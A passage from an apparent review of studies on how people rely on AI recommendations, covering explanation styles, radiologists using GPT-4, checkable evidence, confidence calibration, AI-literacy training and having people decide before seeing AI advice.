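If people follow advice because it sounds convincing, more persuasive wording should make them follow it more. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half guessed whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and half guessed whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also saw an explanation in one of the three styles. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

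Each participant made twenty decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. GPT-4o's own predictions were right about 67–69% of the time for students and 72–76% for incomes.

People followed the AI most when the explanation was neutral, and this was the only style that increased reliance significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more and be right less often. Reliance was lower with the extremely persuasive style than with the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated and sometimes manipulative language put people off. A supplier therefore can't prevent explanations from increasing reliance just by asking the model for a neutral tone.

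The extra reliance did not improve accuracy because much of it was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who saw explanations were less selective, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

Marusich and colleagues did not plan the comparison of right and wrong predictions, so it is weaker evidence than the results for accuracy and overall reliance. They also did not plan the comparison of how many people beat the AI's accuracy, so it is weaker evidence too. About 30% of people did so with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

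An explanation's length can matter as well as its tone. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Mark Steyvers and others (2025), who found that people overestimated how often a language model was right when it explained its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Claims about persuasion can go further than the data. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues first called their 2026 paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. In one experiment, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its confidence score instead. In August the researchers renamed the paper and dropped the claim about persuasion, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They kept both percentages,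 but the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance. If all four worked equally well, differences that large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The best evidence for written explanations comes from medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists twenty real cases each, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. They averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so they were experts in the subject, though not necessarily in AI.

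One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

- a short answer with a diagnosis and little or no explanation;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a brief comment on each (doctors call this a *differential diagnosis*);
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and more masses in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step explanation covered her history and scans and ended with a diagnosis of melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", followed by four other conditions, and did not include melanoma.

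Radiologists who saw the step-by-step format were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Neither the short answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
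|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. That is plausible in comparison with the list, which seems to have narrowed people's thinking. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a doctor stops searching for a sixth. The advantage of the step-by-step explanation was not simply due to length, since it averaged about 189 words and the list about 209.

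The case for the step-by-step format is much weaker when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as without them, so there is no sign that the steps helped them catch mistakes. These figures also come from only twenty patients. GPT-4 misdiagnosed four of them in the step-by-step format (80% accuracy) and five in the short format (75%), so one unusually obvious mistake could change the comparison.

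Some of the gain came from better advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answer, and here GPT-4 was right about one more patient in twenty than with the short format. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis without reading the reasoning would have gained 5 points from the change of format, while the radiologists actually gained 7.2.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the steps had no significant effect. The researchers point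 out that this second test excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. But the groups received different answers in those excluded cases, so they cannot be used to isolate the explanation's effect.

A cleaner experiment would have the model reason step by step for every doctor but show the reasoning to only half of them. If both halves did equally well, a hospital could get the benefit by letting the model reason and showing only the diagnosis.

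The radiologists' results still differ from those at MIT Solve, where the rationale did not improve decisions. One likely reason is that a radiologist can check a claim about a liver mass against the scan, while a screener told that a proposal lacks originality has nothing comparable to check it against. The experiments can't confirm this because they differ in too many other ways, including the participants, the stakes and what counts as a correct answer.

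### Would newer models give different results?

Lane et al. and Spitzer et al. used GPT-4, and Marusich et al. used GPT-4o as of March 2025. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these results may not apply to an official who gets advice from a current one.

Marusich and colleagues expect their results with GPT-4o to hold for more recent models. They gave those models the same instructions, compared the predictions and wording with GPT-4o's, and found no reason to expect a substantially different pattern. However, this comparison did not test how people respond to the newer models' explanations. Better models could make people more or less likely to catch mistakes. When a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, its users get less practice in spotting them, and the model can probably write more persuasive explanations for the mistakes that remain. It may also be better at expressing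 uncertainty, if its developers train it to do so.

An explanation that makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often can still raise their score if the system is accurate enough, as with Explanation A in the example of the hundred cases. In the radiologist study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists would have done better on average by deferring to it more.

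This is a good reason to want people to follow an accurate system, but not a good reason to persuade them with fluent prose. A hospital can instead tell its doctors how often the system has been right on cases like theirs, so that they can adjust how much they rely on it as its accuracy changes. The fluency of a rationale doesn't help them do this, because it stays the same when accuracy falls.

There are reasons besides average accuracy to have a person make the final decision. If a loan officer is there to catch an accurate system's few wrong recommendations, an explanation that makes those errors harder to reject defeats the purpose, even if the officer's overall accuracy rises. If the bank mainly wants the system's recommendations followed, it gains little by paying someone to read the explanations first.

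## What kind of explanation helps people catch a wrong recommendation?

The radiologists could check GPT-4's claims against a scan, but a loan officer who reads "new job: +20 points" has nothing comparable to check it against. The most promising hypothesis is that an explanation helps people reject wrong advice when it makes the advice easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, goes further and argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

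An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to how the system reached its recommendation. Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing a loan and attaches the page of the credit report that shows debts of €50,000. The officer can confirm the debts, which are evidence about the applicant even if the system reached its recommendation in some other way.

### When is a check worth its cost?

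Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice instead of an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer unchecked when checking costs too much. In its simplest form,

value of a check = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error

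In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI recommends which claims to approve. It is wrong in 10% of cases, and each wrong decision costs €100. A check that always finds the error is therefore worth up to €10 per case (0.10 × €100). If checking requires reading the whole file, which takes €12 of an official's time, it makes sense to skip it. If the system also shows the sentence in the file that decides the claim, and this cuts the cost of checking to €4, checking saves a net €6 per case on average.

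But the explanation may also make the AI seem more reliable. If the official comes to believe the AI is wrong in only 3% of cases, the check seems worth €3, less than the €4 it costs, so the official skips it again. The AI is still wrong 10% of the time, and the office loses €10 per case, as it did before it had explanations.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations have helped so little on average because they are hard to check. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, when an AI justifies its estimate of a meal's calories by listing the ingredients, a person checking it has to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

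### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

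In the first experiment, the drawn route made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often. This fits the argument about effort, since solving a small maze is only slightly harder than tracing a route through it. The researchers had also expected the route to help in mazes of 25 by 25, but found no clear effect.

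The second experiment gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"). People who read the words followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the drawing, and about as often as people who got no explanation. The words and the drawing contained the same information, so the drawing must have helped more because it was easier to check.

A third experiment made the mistake obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. The result shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but few real systems could offer such an explanation. Software that can colour the illegal part of a route has already found the error and could withhold the answer instead.

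The other two experiments tested the benefits of checking. People followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They also put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to read, and on explanations for harder mazes.

Few decisions are like a maze, where a wrong answer always contains an error that anyone can see. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", not revealing its accuracy and giving no feedback after the training rounds. The experiments therefore test the effect of reducing the cost of a check from €12 to €4, but not the effect of an explanation that also lowers the perceived risk from 10% to 3%.

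### Evidence beside the answer

Fact-checking is closer to office work, because documents can settle many claims. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the model was, and could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. One group also got written reasons for the verdict, and another got them for the model's certainty or doubt. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

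| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how they treated right or wrong verdicts. However, 83% of people in the group without written reasons opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the other two. As in the study of hospital shift plans, people partly read the explanation instead of the material, but here it did no detectable harm. One reason may be that the explanations quoted the documents. In the windmill case, the explanation included the original author's statement that a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less", which settles the claim.

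People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge AI output. That is plausible, but every group could open the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they helped. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less. They may have seen less risk and therefore less reason to check, but the correlation was weak (−0.29) and doesn't show which caused the other.

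According to Warren and colleagues' summary of an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and others (2025), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources. Yet they opened a link only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen pages with correct information, so anyone who opened one could find the mistake. A link to a poor page, or to a good page that doesn't support the claim, would look just as reassuring to anyone who didn't open it.

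Kim and others also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can easily check for contradictions without consulting another document. But this isn't a dependable safeguard, because a model can be consistent and wrong. As models write more coherently, this warning sign may disappear faster than the errors do.

People opened evidence far more readily in the fact-checking study than in the experiment with links. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The tasks differed in other ways, but one likely reason is that the documents were one click away in the same window. Suppliers could make checking easier still by showing the relevant passage beside the recommendation. Participants also wanted to know who had written the documents, which the researchers had deliberately hidden. Without names, some took statistics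 as a sign of quality, so a passage full of numbers might persuade people even if the numbers were unsound.

### Explanations that point to a clue

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players working in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before settling on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 78% of the time.

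One question asked which element is midway between boron (number 5) and fluorine (number 9) in the periodic table. One AI correctly answered "nitrogen" (number 7), while the other answered "carbon", with sound reasoning but faulty arithmetic. A player who knew the table could find the mistake in the second AI's explanation in a few seconds. An explanation that only described carbon as a well-known element in that part of the table would have been harder to fault.

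Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues recommend writing explanations this way, but they did not assign the explanations at random. Systems that cite clues may also answer questions more accurately, in which case following them would have helped teams even without the cited clues.

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and compared which ones predicted a correct answer with which ones predicted a team's choice. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and contained coherent reasoning, but teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only one feature was among the six best predictors of both, namely whether the explanation drew on evidence in the question.

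### Different tasks, different help

If explanations work by making answers easier to check, the same kind of explanation should help in some tasks but not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares two tasks. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

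In the other experiment, 80 students answered ten verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The "corrected" column in the table shows how often students rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
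| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as with Explanation B in the example of the hundred cases. They also did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The researchers suggest that a written argument is easy to compare with a written question, whereas readers have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The argument would therefore take less effort to check. The expert arguments, taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less, so the wording of the explanation must matter too. The expert arguments for wrong answers may have contained fewer visible flaws than the AI's own.

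Each group had only 20 students, so the gain in corrections was from 22 to 38 out of 80 wrong answers. The paper also reports identical test results for corrections and accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The two experiments used different AI models and different tasks, so the contrast between pictures and words is a plausible but unproven explanation. Still, this is one of the few results in which written explanations clearly did more than increase agreement.

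### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read and can help people decide which recommendations to check. In the benefits office, if a check costs €4 and catching an error saves €100, checking pays for itself whenever the chance of error is above 4%. The official could accept recommendations with a score of 99% and check those with a score of 80%.

Confidence scores help people catch wrong recommendations only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

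Scores also need resolution, meaning they should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecast of 50% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a date for an outdoor wedding.

#### People follow the score

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Most saw an AI's prediction with a confidence score, and some also saw one of four types of explanation. People followed high-confidence predictions about 84% of the time and low-confidence ones about 61% of the time, and they found the decisions easier when the AI's confidence was high. None of the explanation types clearly affected accuracy.

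The confidence score did not help these participants find the errors. Across the eight applications, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants followed the two wrong high-confidence predictions 73% and 85% of the time, but followed the three right low-confidence predictions only 44%, 56% and 71% of the time. Eight cases are too few to judge the AI itself, but they show how people respond to a misleading score.

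Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed part of this experiment together with one on hiring. When the AI was right, high AI confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person was right too, raising the probability from about 49% to 73% for one kind of explanation. In these cases, a correct decision is one that agrees with the AI, so the result confirms that people follow confident advice but doesn't show whether confidence helps them reject wrong advice.

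In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the outcome (high when right, low when wrong), but by only 2 points when it didn't (high when wrong, low when right).

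The contrast is partly built into the design, because anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well when the confidence labels are right and badly when they are wrong. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so one set may have been easier. Finally, calibration describes many predictions together. A well-calibrated system is wrong on one in five of the answers it marks as 80% certain, yet Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

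Participants hardly noticed whether the AI's confidence matched the outcome. On a four-point scale, they rated its help at 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. The level of confidence mattered more to them. They rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87.

#### Why an overconfident score does harm

An overconfident score discourages people from checking when they should. Suppose the benefits system gives a score of 97% to answers that are right only 90% of the time. A check then seems to be worth €3, less than the €4 it costs, so it is reasonable for an official who trusts the score to skip it. Over 1,000 such cases, the office loses €10,000 to undetected errors, when checking every case would have cost €4,000.

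A score that is too low also does harm, but usually less than one that is too high. If the system gives 90% to answers that are right 99% of the time, the official spends €4 on a check worth €1, wasting €3 per case, compared with the €6 lost through overconfidence. This comparison would change in an emergency room, where delay can be dangerous, or if people responded to a low score by rejecting good advice without checking it, as Fregosi and colleagues found participants often did.

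Overconfidence may also explain why probabilities did not help with the law-school questions. The AI often gave a wrong answer a very high probability, so the students had little reason to look again. The quiz players also had the problem of comparing scores from different systems. The AI that answered "carbon" was 93% confident, and the one that answered "nitrogen" was 87% confident. Teams rarely chose an answer because of the scores, and when they did, they were right only 52% of the time.

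#### Does correcting the scores change what people do?

Engineers can recalibrate a system by adjusting its scores to match past outcomes. Nizri and colleagues tested whether this changes users' trust and decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance of repayment. Recalibration cut the average gap between score and outcome from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not change how much people trusted the system or how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

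This doesn't mean calibration is useless. The researchers' method changes the numbers but almost never their order, so someone who cancels on the days with the highest forecasts would cancel on mostly the same days with or without it. The experiments also measured agreement with the forecast, not how good the decisions were. In the benefits office, calibration helps by moving a score across the threshold at which a check becomes worthwhile, and neither experiment had such a threshold.

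Nizri and colleagues got people to follow the forecasts more closely by exaggerating the calibrated scores. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people treat risk, people tend to act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher, and the exaggeration compensates for this. Their formula shows an 80% chance of rain as about 94%, so a reader who takes the number literally gets an overconfident forecast. The method also applies the same average correction to everyone, although people differ in how they treat probabilities.

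People don't always use informative scores well. In the visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. They did this calculation afterwards, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles. But it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that the students didn't use. Similarly, confidence scores didn't raise accuracy in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

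### Decisions that nobody can check yet

A maze or a quiz question already has a correct answer. The student-support officer has no such answer to find, because nothing in the file settles whether the student will drop out next year. The prediction can be wrong even if the officer confirms the failed exam and the unpaid tuition. Fok and Weld argue that in most tasks, people cannot easily verify an AI's recommendation, however it is explained.

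In such cases, a check can find only some of the errors. Suppose an AI's forecasts are wrong 10% of the time, and one error in five comes from a false fact in the file. At the benefits office's costs, checking the facts is worth €2 (0.10 × 0.20 × €100) but costs €4. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. Of 100 forecasts, ten are wrong and the check catches two, so eight of the remaining 98 are still wrong. The chance of error falls only from 10% to about 8%, but an officer who has confirmed every fact in an explanation may feel much surer than that.

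For repeated forecasts, a calibrated score can partly replace a check. Nobody can verify a rain forecast in the morning, but Nizri and colleagues had about 145,000 daily weather records to train and test their system. Outcomes for dropouts and loans arrive so slowly that the students, the economy or the system itself may change before there are enough outcomes to calibrate the scores.

Policy recommendations are even harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends closing a village school with 85% confidence. An official can check the enrolment figures today and the predicted savings in a few years. But whether the savings justify an extra hour on the bus for forty children is a value judgement, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. The official therefore can't compare the 85% with how often similar recommendations turned out to be right, and has no way to tell whether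 it is too high.

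## Can people be trained, or made, to question a recommendation?

Explanations and confidence scores change what a system shows its users. An organisation can also try to change what its staff do with the advice. A student-support office might give its officers a lecture on how machine learning works, or have them practise on old cases and tell them after each one whether the dropout predictor was right. Or it might change the procedure, so that officers must write down their own answer before they see the prediction.

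The methods often grouped together as "AI training" should work in different ways. In the benefits office, a lecture might convince an official that the AI is wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. Practice might teach the official that most of the errors involve self-employed claimants, so that only those files need checking. An official who has to decide before seeing the recommendation must think at least a little about every claim, whatever they believe about AI.

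Methods that look sensible often fail. The interventions in Raees and Papangelis's review included training, explanations and other aids. Seven had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five had a negative effect, and six had no explicit effect.

### Teaching people how AI works

Short lessons looked promising at first. In 2021 Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data, which significantly reduced overreliance. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru (2025) describe both results in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, but their own intervention did not reduce overreliance.

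Thirty-six Estonian students in their final year of school each received one of two texts, assigned at random. The basic text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it well. Students spent about three and a half minutes more on the longer text. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and chose whether to use each solution.

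| | Basic text | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Followed wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discrimination | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Students who read the AI-literacy text rejected significantly more correct solutions. They also followed slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson made students more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If an officer making yes/no decisions with an 80%-accurate system changed by the same amounts, the officer would make about 13 fewer correct decisions in every hundred (0.8 × 17.7 − 0.2 × 7.2).

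Puppart and Aru doubt that the students became suspicious of ChatGPT in general, because general suspicion would also have led them to follow fewer wrong solutions. But the experiment was too small to rule this out. Its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overreliance to a 13-point rise.

Students who read the longer text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, possibly because they already knew about them. The students did the puzzles straight after the reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effect would last. It also didn't measure trust.

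A longer course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

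Two days later, these pupils and others who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils could use the prompt or write their own.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used poor prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
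| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils from the workshop used fewer poor prompts and almost as many good ones, so they did not seem generally suspicious. However, the gap between their use of good and poor prompts did not widen significantly. The clearest change was that they were twice as likely to ask the chatbot for more after a poor prompt.

Suspicion seems to have done some harm to pupils who lacked the skill to write a good prompt themselves. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it. Scores did not drop among pupils who had taken the workshop, who may have learned what a prompt needs to contain as well as when to doubt one.

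The study may overstate the workshop's effect. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen than the rest, their absence would have raised the workshop group's results. Because the workshop combined lessons with practice, the study can't show which helped. The workshop also taught pupils to notice when a question or answer was incomplete, whereas an official often has to notice when a complete and fluent answer is wrong.

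Pupils' attitudes hardly changed. They answered a questionnaire on trust in AI and other topics before and after the workshop, and no single topic showed a clear shift. Their questionnaire answers had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01).

Other trials show that people can learn about AI quickly, which is easier than learning when to follow it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and others in which people watched five three-minute videos that explained AI and showed effective and problematic ways of using ChatGPT. They gained more knowledge of AI, and more confidence in their own ability, than a control group that spent the same amount of time.

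In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain on data literacy. But they scored no higher on the two questions about AI persuasion, which are the most relevant to resisting a convincing but wrong recommendation.

People may also value training that barely helps them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials on the patterns that a model used to detect fake reviews. Participants studied written guidelines, examples or both, then judged reviews without help. The tutorials improved their accuracy only slightly, yet up to 90% of participants found them useful.

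The content of a lesson may matter more than its length. If officers hear only that AI makes mistakes, they have equal reason to doubt every recommendation and may reject right and wrong ones alike. Chiang and Yin warned people about a particular situation in which models do badly. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors* also cites research in which tutorials about a specific model helped people calibrate their reliance on it. For the support office, the most useful lesson might be a single sentence: the predictor is right about 95% of students who came straight from school, but only 50% of those who returned to education as adults.

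### Practising on a system's mistakes

The office can teach that sentence only if someone has already worked out where the predictor fails. Otherwise, officers have to learn from the predictor's mistakes, and an accurate one makes few. If it is right 95% of the time, twenty cases contain one error on average, and there is a 36% chance that they contain none (0.95²⁰). An officer would need to see 59 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error.

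The officer also learns little from a single error. Suppose the predictor is wrong about a student who has unpaid tuition, an evening job and a failed exam. Any of these may have misled it, or none of them. The officer might need to see ten errors to notice that most involve evening jobs, and at 95% accuracy that would take about 200 cases. An officer who checks every prediction will also find that nineteen checks out of twenty were unnecessary, and so has a good reason to stop checking.

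People learn faster when the errors are concentrated in one group. The dropout predictor would make about one mistake on twenty students from school and five on ten adult students. An officer who knew the outcomes could notice this after a few dozen cases, but the outcomes won't be known for a year or more.

Lu and Yin report three randomised experiments in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When people had little or no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This is reasonable if their confidence is usually justified. But an officer who wrongly believes that every student with unpaid tuition will drop out would come to rely more on a system that makes the same mistake.

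Errors are rare, but trainers can collect past ones and present many of them in a short course. Trainees may then expect far too many errors. The Patriot crews never had such training, although tests had shown that their system sometimes misclassified aircraft.

In a hypothetical training course, half the predictions are wrong. Before the course, an officer follows 95% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones. Afterwards, the officer follows 80% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 5 percentage points to 60.

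| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, system 75% accurate | 74% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, system 95% accurate | 91% | 80% |

The course helps with the less accurate system but does harm with the more accurate one, even though the officer is now much better at spotting errors. In every hundred cases with the 95%-accurate system, the officer rejects about 14 more right predictions and only three or four more wrong ones. The course would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong prediction did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Otherwise, the trainers would need to correct the officer's expectations, for example by stating the real error rate and ending the course with a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions.

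Using an AI system for a long time is a poor substitute for this kind of practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed possible misinformation with a chatbot over four weeks. They judged it more accurately with the chatbot's help, but lost this advantage when they then judged other items alone. Their unaided accuracy fell over the four weeks. The researchers attribute at least part of the decline within each session to short-term dependence on the AI or to fatigue.

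*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a similar result from a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others with 994 students. Those who practised with a standard assistant based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the control group in a later assessment without it. Another version made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers, which considerably reduced the loss.

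Neither study tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. But an officer usually catches a wrong prediction by judging the student's case independently of the system. If using the system weakens that judgment, officers could become worse at catching its mistakes as they gain experience with it.

### Making people decide first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement while someone is making a decision. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and others tested several, which made people wait before seeing an AI's recommendation, let them choose whether to see it, or made them give their own answer before seeing it and a final answer afterwards.

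According to Spillner and colleagues, having people answer before they saw the recommendation reduced overreliance more than showing them the recommendation with an explanation. It also led to lower trust.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people with a low *need for cognition*, who tend to enjoy effortful thinking less, are more likely to overrely.

Two other experiments seem to support making people decide first, though neither shows that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong. In one, veterinary radiologists who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, people who answered first made better decisions. Spillner and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have risen in such experiments because answering first led people to agree more often with a system that was more accurate than they were.

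Their own experiment with the dropout predictor found the opposite of Buçinca's result. The 146 people who gave their own answer before seeing the prediction accepted more wrong predictions than the 152 who saw it immediately. The odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high for those who answered first, so someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61%. This happened both with and without explanations. Answering first also lengthened the whole study from an average of 13.8 minutes to 16.4.

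Boredom is unlikely to explain the result, because participants who did not care about the task could have answered first and then ignored the prediction, which would have reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues think people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. However, the result depends on only four wrong predictions, the same for everyone, and participants knew that no real student would be affected.

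Another experiment suggests that answering first gives people only weak protection against wrong AI advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people twenty questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it 42% of the time (200 of 481).

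Participants were about as likely to be misled by wrong advice as to benefit from right advice. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right in 78% of cases. Everyone answered once before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it immediately.

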